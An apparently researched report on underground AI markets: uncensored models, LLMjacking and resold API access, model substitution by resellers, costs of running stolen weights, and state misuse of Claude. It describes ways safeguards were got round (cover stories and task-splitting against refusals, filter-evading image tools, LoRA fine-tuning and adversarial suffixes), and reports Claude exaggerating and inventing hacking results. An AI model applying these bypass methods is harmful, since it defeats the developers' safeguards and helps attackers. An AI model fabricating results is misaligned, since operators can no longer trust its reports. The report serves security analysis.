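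About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed versions of other uncensored models, which leaves around 3,000. The most popular entry, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that Mistral released without built-in moderation. People download it for many legitimate projects, so download totals don't show how many criminals use these models. Weidmann's figure of 13 million downloads for more than 3,500 models made with Heretic, which is his own count, has the same problem.

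Most of the developers weren't advertising help with hacking. Lin and colleagues found erotic role-play as a stated purpose in 3,446 of the descriptions, unrestricted coding in 807 and offensive cybersecurity in 413. Of the 52 websites, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered hacking or malicious code. Some of this is very harmful in other ways. Muah.AI, for instance, has reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse.

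This supply makes it hard to charge much for an uncensored chatbot. On the forums, experienced users explain to beginners how to build their own version of WormGPT, and one posted a script for a free "DarkGPT" along with a list of models to run it on. Sellers can still charge for convenience, since good models need expensive hardware and some skill to set up.

Legal businesses now also sell that convenience. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered versions of recent open models, including GLM-5.3, through a website and an API. The company says it serves people who test computer systems for weaknesses and need a model that will imitate an attacker. That is a real need, as Hugging Face found after its own break-in. But Abliteration.ai doesn't yet have robust identity checks, so a criminal could probably sign up too.

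Hugging Face has removed at least one model marketed for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker, but thousands of uncensored models remain. Removing them all would inconvenience sellers but not end the supply. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

### How much do criminals use dark AI?

The evidence so far concerns what is for sale. To find out how criminals use these products, researchers have to look at what criminals tell each other.

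Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings from Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums for the names of uncensored models and found only 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted an application, and most of the rest gave advice on building one. This count is a minimum, because the search would miss sellers who hide which model they use, as Muah.AI did. Even so, 32 is a small number for three of the forums best known for this trade.

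Hughes and colleagues had far more material and followed it over time. They ran a keyword search on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They used software to group these by topic, then closely read 3,203 threads and went through more than 20,000 others.

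Sellers advertised new dark AI services on most of the major forums until late 2024, but discussion of them had already been falling since early that year. It was never large. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time, and none of the AI topics that the software picked out drew more than 100 threads in a month. (The monthly figures are too low, because the software failed to sort many relevant threads. In six sections devoted to AI on one forum, it left 44 per cent of them out.)

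The threads contain little sign that the services were useful. Most people asked for free access or speculated about how AI would affect hacking. Those who had tried a service often reported that it couldn't write working code unless the user already knew what they were doing. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used the services to learn to hack or to make a working tool. They cite an earlier study of 160 forum threads that also found very little successful use.

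They argue that beginners didn't need a dark AI service because ready-made attack scripts already circulate on these forums, some of them free, and a newcomer can run one without understanding it. Experienced programmers benefit from AI, but mostly for routine jobs such as fixing errors, which an ordinary chatbot will do without a jailbreak. The clearest uses were in large-scale, low-profit schemes: filling websites with machine-written text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and romance scams.

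As interest in dark AI faded, users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks had become difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some switched to running open models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody else can update the model. But they found these models slower and generally much worse.

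Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and closely read 575 of the newer ones. From January, many forum members began using Claude for programming, as legitimate developers did, so ordinary AI seems to be the strongest competitor to criminal AI. They used Claude overwhelmingly for generic code, and beginners still struggled to get anything useful out of it.

Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards work even though people can get around them, because the extra effort discourages large-scale use. That explanation fits the complaints about jailbreaks, but it is less convincing for dark AI, which already had its safeguards removed. Poor models and freely available scripts better explain the lack of interest in dark AI.

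### Why security companies describe a bigger market

By contrast, Google's Threat Intelligence Group wrote in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) that the underground market for illicit AI tools had matured during the year, with several products for phishing, writing malware and finding software flaws. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, went further in a speech at a conference in November 2026, quoted by Stokel-Walker, saying that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails".

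Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Google was describing the range of tools on sale, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked for people who had used them successfully. A seller can put a new name on someone else's model in an afternoon, so the number of products may grow while hardly anyone buys them. Muah.AI illustrates the gap between interest and sales. It had over 14,000 active users on its discussion server, but Lin and colleagues could find only 183 accounts that mentioned paying for a membership at any time since September 2023. (The true number is probably higher, since most customers have no reason to announce a purchase.)

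The two sides also watch different people. Security companies investigate break-ins at their customers, and Google can see some misuse of Gemini. Their most serious cases tend to involve state hackers and professional gangs, who are unlikely to discuss their methods on a forum that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues left those groups out of their study and accept that some of the trade may have moved to private channels.

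Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have a commercial reason to present a few experiments as a major threat, and that they seldom publish the data behind their reports. Kurtz was exaggerating, because the best open models still trail the best closed ones. The academics have a point of view too, since they treat much of the alarm about AI as hype and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". But they explain how they chose their threads, and other researchers can apply to use the same collection.

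The forum evidence is stronger on chatbots marketed to criminals. It covers several years, includes customers' opinions, and agrees with what some sellers admitted. Google's findings about Xanthorox also support it, since the supposedly custom-built product was a wrapper. The forums provide almost no evidence either way about skilled groups that use AI privately, and the companies may well be right that the danger from them is growing.

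### Are stolen weights for sale?

None of the three studies reports anyone selling the stolen weights of a closed model. Two of them probably would have missed such a sale, because the *Malla* researchers were looking for services and Lin and colleagues searched for the names of open models. Hughes and colleagues had a better chance of finding one. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude", "Gemini" and "model", so a thread offering Claude's weights on one of their forums should have been in their collection. However, they read only part of that collection, and their software needed at least ten similar threads to recognise a topic. They could therefore have missed a single advertisement, but probably not a busy trade on those forums.

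There are also practical reasons to doubt that such a trade exists. Someone who had stolen a leading model could offer it privately to a government or a rival company, which could pay for it and would have the hardware to run it. A public listing would alert the developer, and the first buyer could copy the model at no cost and resell it. Both well-known leaks, LLaMA and miqu, reached the public as free uploads.

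A seller would also have trouble proving that stolen weights were real. Letting buyers chat with the model wouldn't be enough, because a wrapper around an ordinary paid account would give the same answers. Buyers would have to run the files themselves and compare the results with the official model's, much as people did with miqu. Nobody is known to have done this with weights bought on a criminal market, so claims that such weights are on sale remain unproven.

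## How is access to closed models stolen and resold?

Many people sell access to leading closed models, though there is no good evidence that anyone sells the weights. Sellers of access need only a login or an *API key*. An API key is the string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account to bill, so anyone who has it can use the model at the account holder's expense.

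Suppliers collect keys and accounts, by theft or in other ways, and a reseller loads them into a *proxy*, a server that passes requests and answers between the reseller's customers and the AI companies. The customer pays the reseller and changes one setting, the address to which their software sends requests. For each request, the proxy picks an account from its pool, forwards the request under that account and returns the answer. If an AI company closes the account, the proxy switches to another, and the customer may not notice.

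Access can be resold using free, legal software. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, names two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which anyone can use to spread requests across several of their own accounts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 11 of the 17 resale services they identified ran on such programs.

### Where the accounts come from

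Programmers sometimes leave keys in code that they publish. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), covering an investigation by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, describes a group that collected keys from public GitHub code and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. Other thieves infect programmers' computers. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, malware that steals passwords from web browsers now also searches for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain keys in plain text.

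Most often, though, the intruders in Google's cases got in with a stolen login for a company's cloud account. Many businesses rent AI models from the same provider that runs their other software, so one login can give access to both. In several incidents, the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had left switched off. Even a company that doesn't use AI can therefore receive a very large bill for it.

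Other hijackers look for model servers that a business has connected to the internet without a password. Symantec set up a decoy server of this kind, which received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, Help Net Security reports. Most of the requests were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files. The total shows how quickly strangers will try an open server, but it doesn't measure how many hijackings succeed. One attacker can also use many addresses, so the number of addresses isn't the number of attackers.

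Resellers can also build up a pool of access without breaking into anything. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes merchants who register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit, using services that supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks. Some resellers send their customers' questions to the support chatbots on other companies' websites, which sometimes answer questions on any topic. Others pay by card and then get the card company to reverse the payment.

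State-backed hackers use the same methods. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that one group it links to China had tried a script that registers premium AI accounts, handles the sign-up tests and immediately cancels the accounts. Another such group pooled Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts with a free relay program. Pooling saves these groups money and protects their work from bans, because losing one account has almost no effect on it.

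### LLMjacking

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described thieves who sold stolen access, both to people whom AI companies had banned and to organisations in countries under sanctions.

LLMjacking resembles the older crime of taking over a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but it costs the victim money much faster. Google and Mandiant handled cases in 2026 in which the charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the victim shut the attackers out. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a case that CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026. The intruder had a key to a company's cloud account but at first couldn't reach the AI models. After obtaining wider permissions and completing the provider's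 application for access, the intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many of them seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

Providers limit how fast an account can send requests, but thieves can get around this by creating new accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who repeatedly created sub-accounts within a victim's cloud account, deleted them after brief use, and checked the billing page to see how much the theft had cost the victim.

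Google calls services that buy and resell stolen access "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. One of Jet Night's suppliers of stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving one organisation with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so a victim's bill doesn't measure what the thieves earned.

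Underground prices for accounts can be very low. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Google's researchers had found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. Such an offer makes sense only if bans are common and new accounts are cheap to get. (It may also be just another scam.)

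Even so, in its own report that month, Google found that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled in 2026. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) adds that company accounts sell for much more than private ones. This is because a private subscription has a usage cap, while a company's cloud account may let a thief keep spending until somebody notices.

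Google and CrowdStrike sell protection against these attacks, and neither has published a count of incidents that outsiders could check. But individual victims' losses support their account. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect who opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of charges he hadn't authorised. Kirk works for Okta, another security vendor. A Google adviser quoted by Infor.pl said his team had seen only a handful of incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw a whole ecosystem. That probably reflects real growth, though investigators also identify more cases of a crime once it has a name.

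Some intruders steal computing power and run their own model on it. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running open-weight models on victims' cloud servers. These models are weaker than Claude or GPT, but no AI company can read the group's prompts.

### The Storm-2139 case

The best-known legal action against this trade is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used keys stolen from customers to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for businesses.

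Microsoft divided the group into people who built the tools, people who adapted and sold them, and users. The tools let someone with no programming skill generate images on a stranger's account and were designed to get past the service's filters. Users made images that Microsoft forbids, including sexual images of celebrities. They were therefore paying to get around the safeguards as well as to use computing billed to someone else.

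A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Members then speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they match what Google's investigators described almost two years later, with some people stealing access and others selling it. The case shows why resellers are hard to stop in court. Microsoft could seize the website quickly, but the people it named were in four jurisdictions.

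### Transfer stations

Much of the demand comes from ordinary people whom AI companies refuse to serve. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic also excludes China, and since September 2025 it has refused any company more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. Customers also need a foreign phone number and payment card, and in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some of them for identity documents.

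A Chinese programmer who wants Claude can buy access through a transfer station (中转站), which takes payment through Alipay or WeChat and forwards requests from a server abroad. According to Qian, stations advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, and lists rank them by price and reliability. The customers include professors, students, hobbyists and businesses. Smaller resellers buy access in bulk from the stations and sell it to individuals.

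The trade is illegal in China too, because AI services there must register with the authorities. Qian says that small stations generally get away with it and that the government has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models. She notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and implies that much of it comes from China. She says that she herself reaches Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore. The ranking alone is weak evidence, though, because Singapore is also rich and has many technology companies.

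Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of ordinary demand. They searched the published code behind research papers for the web addresses of resale services and found 17 services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers, and most of the researchers worked in places such as China where access is restricted. They left the reseller's address in code that anyone could read, so they probably did not think they were taking part in a crime.

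Price also matters where access is legal. A student may not be able to afford a $200 subscription, and an American start-up can save money by buying from a discount relay. *What the Middleman Delivers*, a study described below, bought all its access from the United States.

### How a reseller can charge a tenth of the price

Transfer stations often sell $1 worth of tokens for 1 yuan, about 14 cents. Stolen keys could explain such prices, but Qian lists several other ways resellers can get tokens cheaply: free credits, other people's unused allowances, and discounts meant for universities. Resellers can also split Anthropic's flat-rate $200 monthly plan among several customers, because a heavy user can get far more out of the plan than $200 would buy through the API.

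A low price alone doesn't show that a seller is using stolen keys. Google inferred that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys because it charged $60, while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. But transfer stations offer bigger discounts, and at least some do so without theft. Google is probably right about Jet Night anyway, because it traced stolen keys to the service. Jet Night also kept announcing outages, which Google attributes to victims cancelling their keys.

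A reseller can also make more money by cheating the customer. The proxy can answer a request for an expensive model with a cheap one and label the answer with the expensive model's name, or it can overstate how many tokens the customer used. Chinese users complain of access that has been "watered down" (掺水). Some extra charges arise without any cheating, because a proxy that keeps switching accounts loses a discount. AI companies charge less when a request repeats text that the same account sent recently, as happens throughout a long programming session.

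The reseller can read everything that passes through the proxy, including customers' private code. Chinese developers told Qian that some stations make their real profit by selling records of this traffic, for instance as training data for distillation, but Qian calls the claim unverified.

### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

Two studies bought access from resellers and compared the answers with those of the official service.

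| | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of testing | September to December 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| Sellers tested | 3 | 20 |
| Models ordered | Eight from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 |
| Main test | Which known model the answers most resemble | Accuracy on questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong |
| Main result | 11 of 24 purchases resembled a different model | 9 of 20 sellers differed from the official service; 6 differed again on retesting |

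Zhang and colleagues chose three popular services and ordered eight models from each. They used a *fingerprinting* program, which sends a model carefully chosen questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. To check the method, they built their own test services and secretly swapped the models behind half of them. The program was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3 per cent of the time.

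In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model they had ordered. This 46 per cent failure rate sounds like wholesale fraud, but the individual results are more mixed. Six of the 24 purchases were of DeepSeek's models, which accounted for four of the mismatches. That leaves seven mismatches among the 18 orders for closed American models, and in four of those the buyer seemed to have received a larger or newer model than the one ordered. For example, two services supplied something resembling Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who had asked for Gemini 2.0 Flash. (One of them charged about seven times the official price of the older model.)

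A weak open model seemed to have replaced an American one in only three cases, and two of those are doubtful. The fingerprinting program matched two supposed GPT-5 services to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. But these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size, solved just 3 per cent of the problems. The services were almost certainly using a much stronger model than GLM-4-9B. The program can only match a service to models in its library, so it may have returned the closest match for a model that wasn't there. The third case is more convincing, because a service sold as GPT-4o mini both resembled Qwen2.5-7B and did badly at mathematics.

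In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Qian cites this as an example of model swapping, but all three services had passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model and saved money by turning off its reasoning. The three scores were also almost identical, so a shared supplier or a common technical setting seems more likely than three separate decisions to cheat. Whatever the cause, a doctor who relied on such a service would get less accurate answers than Google's API provides.

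*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more sellers and newer models. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it could usually answer but that at least two of three cheaper models usually couldn't, and asked each question five times. Ten of the 20 sellers charged less than the official price. Seven of those ten gave answers that differed measurably from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The result therefore suggests a link with price, but Wu and colleagues don't claim to have proved one.

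They tested again 11 to 18 days later. Five of the cheap sellers and one of the others differed from the official service in both rounds. The worst of them got 41 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 questions right in the first round, while the official service got them all right. Some sellers changed between rounds. One that charged full price for GPT-6 Astra passed the first test but in the second sometimes claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Its other answers to the same questions were correct, which would fit with the seller sending some of its traffic to an older model.

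Wrong answers don't prove that a seller swapped the model, however, because hidden instructions could also make the real model answer badly. In an early trial, removing an instruction to refuse coincided with a rise in Claude's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. Five sellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official service did for the same text. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens, and three sellers reported more than 4,400. The five sellers may have been adding hidden instructions to every request or inflating the count. All five were among the six sellers that failed both accuracy tests. The account balance could be checked at only one of the five, and that seller charged the customer for the extra tokens.

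A reseller may pass a test for model substitution and still be substituting models. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Their test detected this only 4 per cent of the time, but it detected the substitution every time when the substitute was Claude Haiku 4.5.

Neither study gives a failure rate for the whole market. Zhang and colleagues tested three services popular with researchers. Wu and colleagues considered only sellers that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal, which excludes most Chinese transfer stations and any seller that deals only in cryptocurrency. Sellers in criminal markets are unlikely to be more honest than those in either sample, but no one seems to have tested them in the same way.

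Advertisements for cheap Claude access, and even customers' receipts, are weak evidence of how far Claude's capabilities have spread, because some customers are given a worse model. A company that distils a model through a reseller's proxy may therefore be training on the wrong model's answers. But in the larger study, 11 of the 20 sellers showed no measurable difference from the real model in the first round, so a good deal of resold access appears to be genuine. A $1 million bill on a hijacked account is stronger evidence that someone used the model, because it comes from the company that ran it.

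### Billing fraud or distillation?

A bill doesn't show why somebody used a model. When OpenCode, which makes an open-source programming assistant, suffered a breach in October 2026, the company called it a distillation attack. Outside observers disputed that, and billing fraud was the obvious alternative explanation.

Stealing access for resale and stealing it for distillation look much the same to the victim. In both, attackers send a huge number of requests to the best models available, using accounts that belong to other people or that they opened under false names. In distillation, they later use the responses to train another model, on computers the victim can't see. CrowdStrike has a third category, in which the attacker runs up the bill simply to hurt the victim.

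The content of requests can help distinguish distillers from resellers. A distiller's prompts tend to be repetitive and narrowly focused, whereas a reseller's customers send a mix of half-finished code, homework and conversation in several languages. But distillation can also look like resale, as it would have when DeepSeek and Moonshot AI allegedly passed live customer conversations to Claude. And a reseller can sell its records of ordinary use as training data without any change in the requests.

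In February 2026 Anthropic described a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts as part of a distillation campaign. Qian argues that such networks belong to a much larger market that serves everyone, and that Anthropic and the White House have mistaken them for something Chinese laboratories designed for themselves. The laboratories could still be among the market's customers.

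Victims also have reasons to prefer the term "distillation attack", which suggests that a sophisticated rival wanted their technology, to "billing fraud", which suggests that someone left a key exposed. That doesn't show that OpenCode was wrong. But where investigators have traced hijacked access to a buyer, as with Jet Night, the buyer has usually been a reseller, so billing fraud is the better first guess unless the requests themselves point to distillation.

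## What does someone gain from stolen weights or bought access?

A buyer of resold access can use a leading model within minutes, while a thief with the weights still needs computers that can hold them and people who can set up the model. The thief also needs a reason to do this work when other capable models are free to download.

### Running a stolen model

The chips that run AI models are fast only when the data is in their own memory, so in practice all the weights have to fit there. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up a terabyte. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief needs at least 13 of them to run the model. Many models use only some of their weights for each token. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI lists a Qwen model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time. This reduces the arithmetic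 but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different weights.

Thirteen chips leave little memory for running the model. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token. In a plausible design with 60 layers, each storing 2,048 one-byte numbers per token, a session of 100,000 tokens needs about 12 gigabytes. Thirteen chips have 40 gigabytes to spare, enough for three such sessions at once. Sixteen chips, or two standard servers, have room for 22 sessions.

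| What the thief wants to do with one trillion weights | Memory for the weights | Chips of 80 gigabytes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run them at 4 bits each, with some loss of quality | 0.5 terabytes | 7 |
| Run them at 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 13 |
| Run them at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 25 |
| Train all of them further | About 16 terabytes | 200 |

Further training needs much more memory than running the model because the usual method stores about 16 bytes per weight, including a record of recent adjustments. Another method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, so it needs little more memory than running the model.

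If a chip rents for $3 an hour, sixteen of them cost about $420,000 a year. Sixteen chips would serve a small team, but a public service with millions of users needs many thousands.

The thief also needs software that splits the model across the chips and feeds it requests. Free programs such as vLLM do this for open-weight models, but engineers would have to adapt them to a closed model with an unusual design. The necessary skills are no longer rare. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the think tank CNAS, describes Z.AI's GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights that is compatible with Huawei's chips. A country whose companies build and run such models has people who could run a stolen one, possibly without American hardware.

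A leading state can easily afford all this. A large AI company already has the chips and the engineers, but each engineer who works on a stolen model is another person who might reveal the theft. The company also can't sell the model openly without risking that someone will recognize it.

A criminal group could perhaps find the money, since $420,000 is within the $1 million that RAND assumes a syndicate can spend on one operation. It would have more trouble finding trustworthy staff, and would have to either buy conspicuous hardware or put the stolen files on somebody else's servers. It also has less reason to steal a model, because it doesn't need to if it can wait for a comparable one to become openly available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the leading models within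 a year.

### Safeguards on stolen and bought models

Developers run filters, monitoring and bans on their own systems, so these don't affect someone who has taken the weights. The model's trained refusals remain, but a thief can remove them, as people do with open-weight models.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that fine-tuning with one graphics processor and less than $200 cut the model's refusals to about 1 per cent on two sets of harmful requests, while preserving its general abilities. Altering a model more than ten times that size would cost more, but still a trivial amount for anyone able to run it. Like abliteration, this fine-tuning adds no knowledge, so it can't restore dangerous material that the developer kept out of the training data.

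A thief can also use the weights to attack the official version of the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software with access to open models' weights could find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models that the researchers could reach only through an API. Someone with an exact copy of the target could presumably do better, and could make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing.

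People with bought access still face safeguards, as several cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software with free accounts. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models blocked the most dangerous topics, so the researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

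The developer can also close accounts, and Anthropic banned 832 for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But a banned user may return. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a reseller platform that served virologists in unsupported countries, and its operator returned within days. If Claude would refuse a question, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company.

A ban also doesn't undo finished work. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards, collecting data from the country's mobile operators and building dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system still works because it runs on local models. Someone who needs a leading model only to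 write software can get most of the benefit before being banned.

### What states have done with ordinary accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

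The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software then broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and explore the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. It used mostly free, standard hacking tools.

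With stolen weights, the group wouldn't have needed the cover story. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning its accounts and warning victims, which it couldn't have done if the group had run the model on its own computers. But the operators would still have had to check everything, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

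The September 2026 report links another user to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. This user had Claude build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and worked through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot batteries and major air bases. Another user in China, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. The user had Claude criticise each draft in the role of a hostile expert.

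A Russian-speaking group automated even more of its work. Whenever security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it went unnoticed again. Its targets were mainly in Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service. According to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Internazionale, Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

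Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it can't tell whether the radar software ever reached a military unit. But if its account is broadly right, states can get a lot of useful work out of accounts anyone could open. None of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

These users also exposed their target lists to an American company, which says it shares such findings with the authorities where appropriate. For a military, avoiding that exposure may matter as much as having a better model. It could also avoid exposure by running an open-weight model on its own computers, and the user with the Taiwan scenario was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. But only stolen weights would give a foreign military both privacy and the full ability of a leading American model.

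### How good are the free models?

How much a thief gains depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the closed ones. The July 2026 estimate below comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. The other estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Published | What the test covers | How far open models trail |
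|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall performance | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall performance | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Assembling IKEA furniture from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figure for May is an average since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. The open models trailed by 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so the same difference in ability can look like four months or eight, depending on how one converts points into time. Individual scores are also uncertain. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, with a margin of error from 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

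AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested them in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking when it was released, so the headline range of four to seven months understates how far V4-Pro lags on longer attacks. The simulated network had no human defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded target.

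The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The open models rarely refused, and when V4-Pro did, AISI simply tried again.

*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If so, the four-month gap in Epoch AI's index would be closer to eight months. The analysis compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. But some of the extra gap may come from hosting companies that run open models badly.

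The American government's testing centre, CAISI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The gap could be this large even if open models lag by only a few months, because the closed models improved so much in that time. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its estimate of the lag can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them.

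### Is a lead of a few months worth stealing?

On these figures, someone who steals a newly released model has at most about half a year before anyone can download an equivalent. Copying out the weights and getting them to run takes perhaps several weeks of that time. This is a strong argument that theft of weights matters less than people fear, but it leaves out several things.

Even a few months' lead over free models is useful to a hacker. When a software maker fixes a flaw, it often publishes the corrected code before users receive the update, and a fast attacker can exploit the flaw in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a free model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. A thief with a much stronger model could stockpile unknown flaws, or get into networks and stay there, and would keep those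 gains after the free models caught up. But the Firefox result also supports the view that a stolen model adds less, because an attacker could already do serious damage with a free one.

The estimates also compare models by release date, but developers test a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. If open models trail by four months and a thief takes a model two months before its release, the thief's lead is six months, minus the time spent on the theft. If the developer never releases the model, the lead could be much longer.

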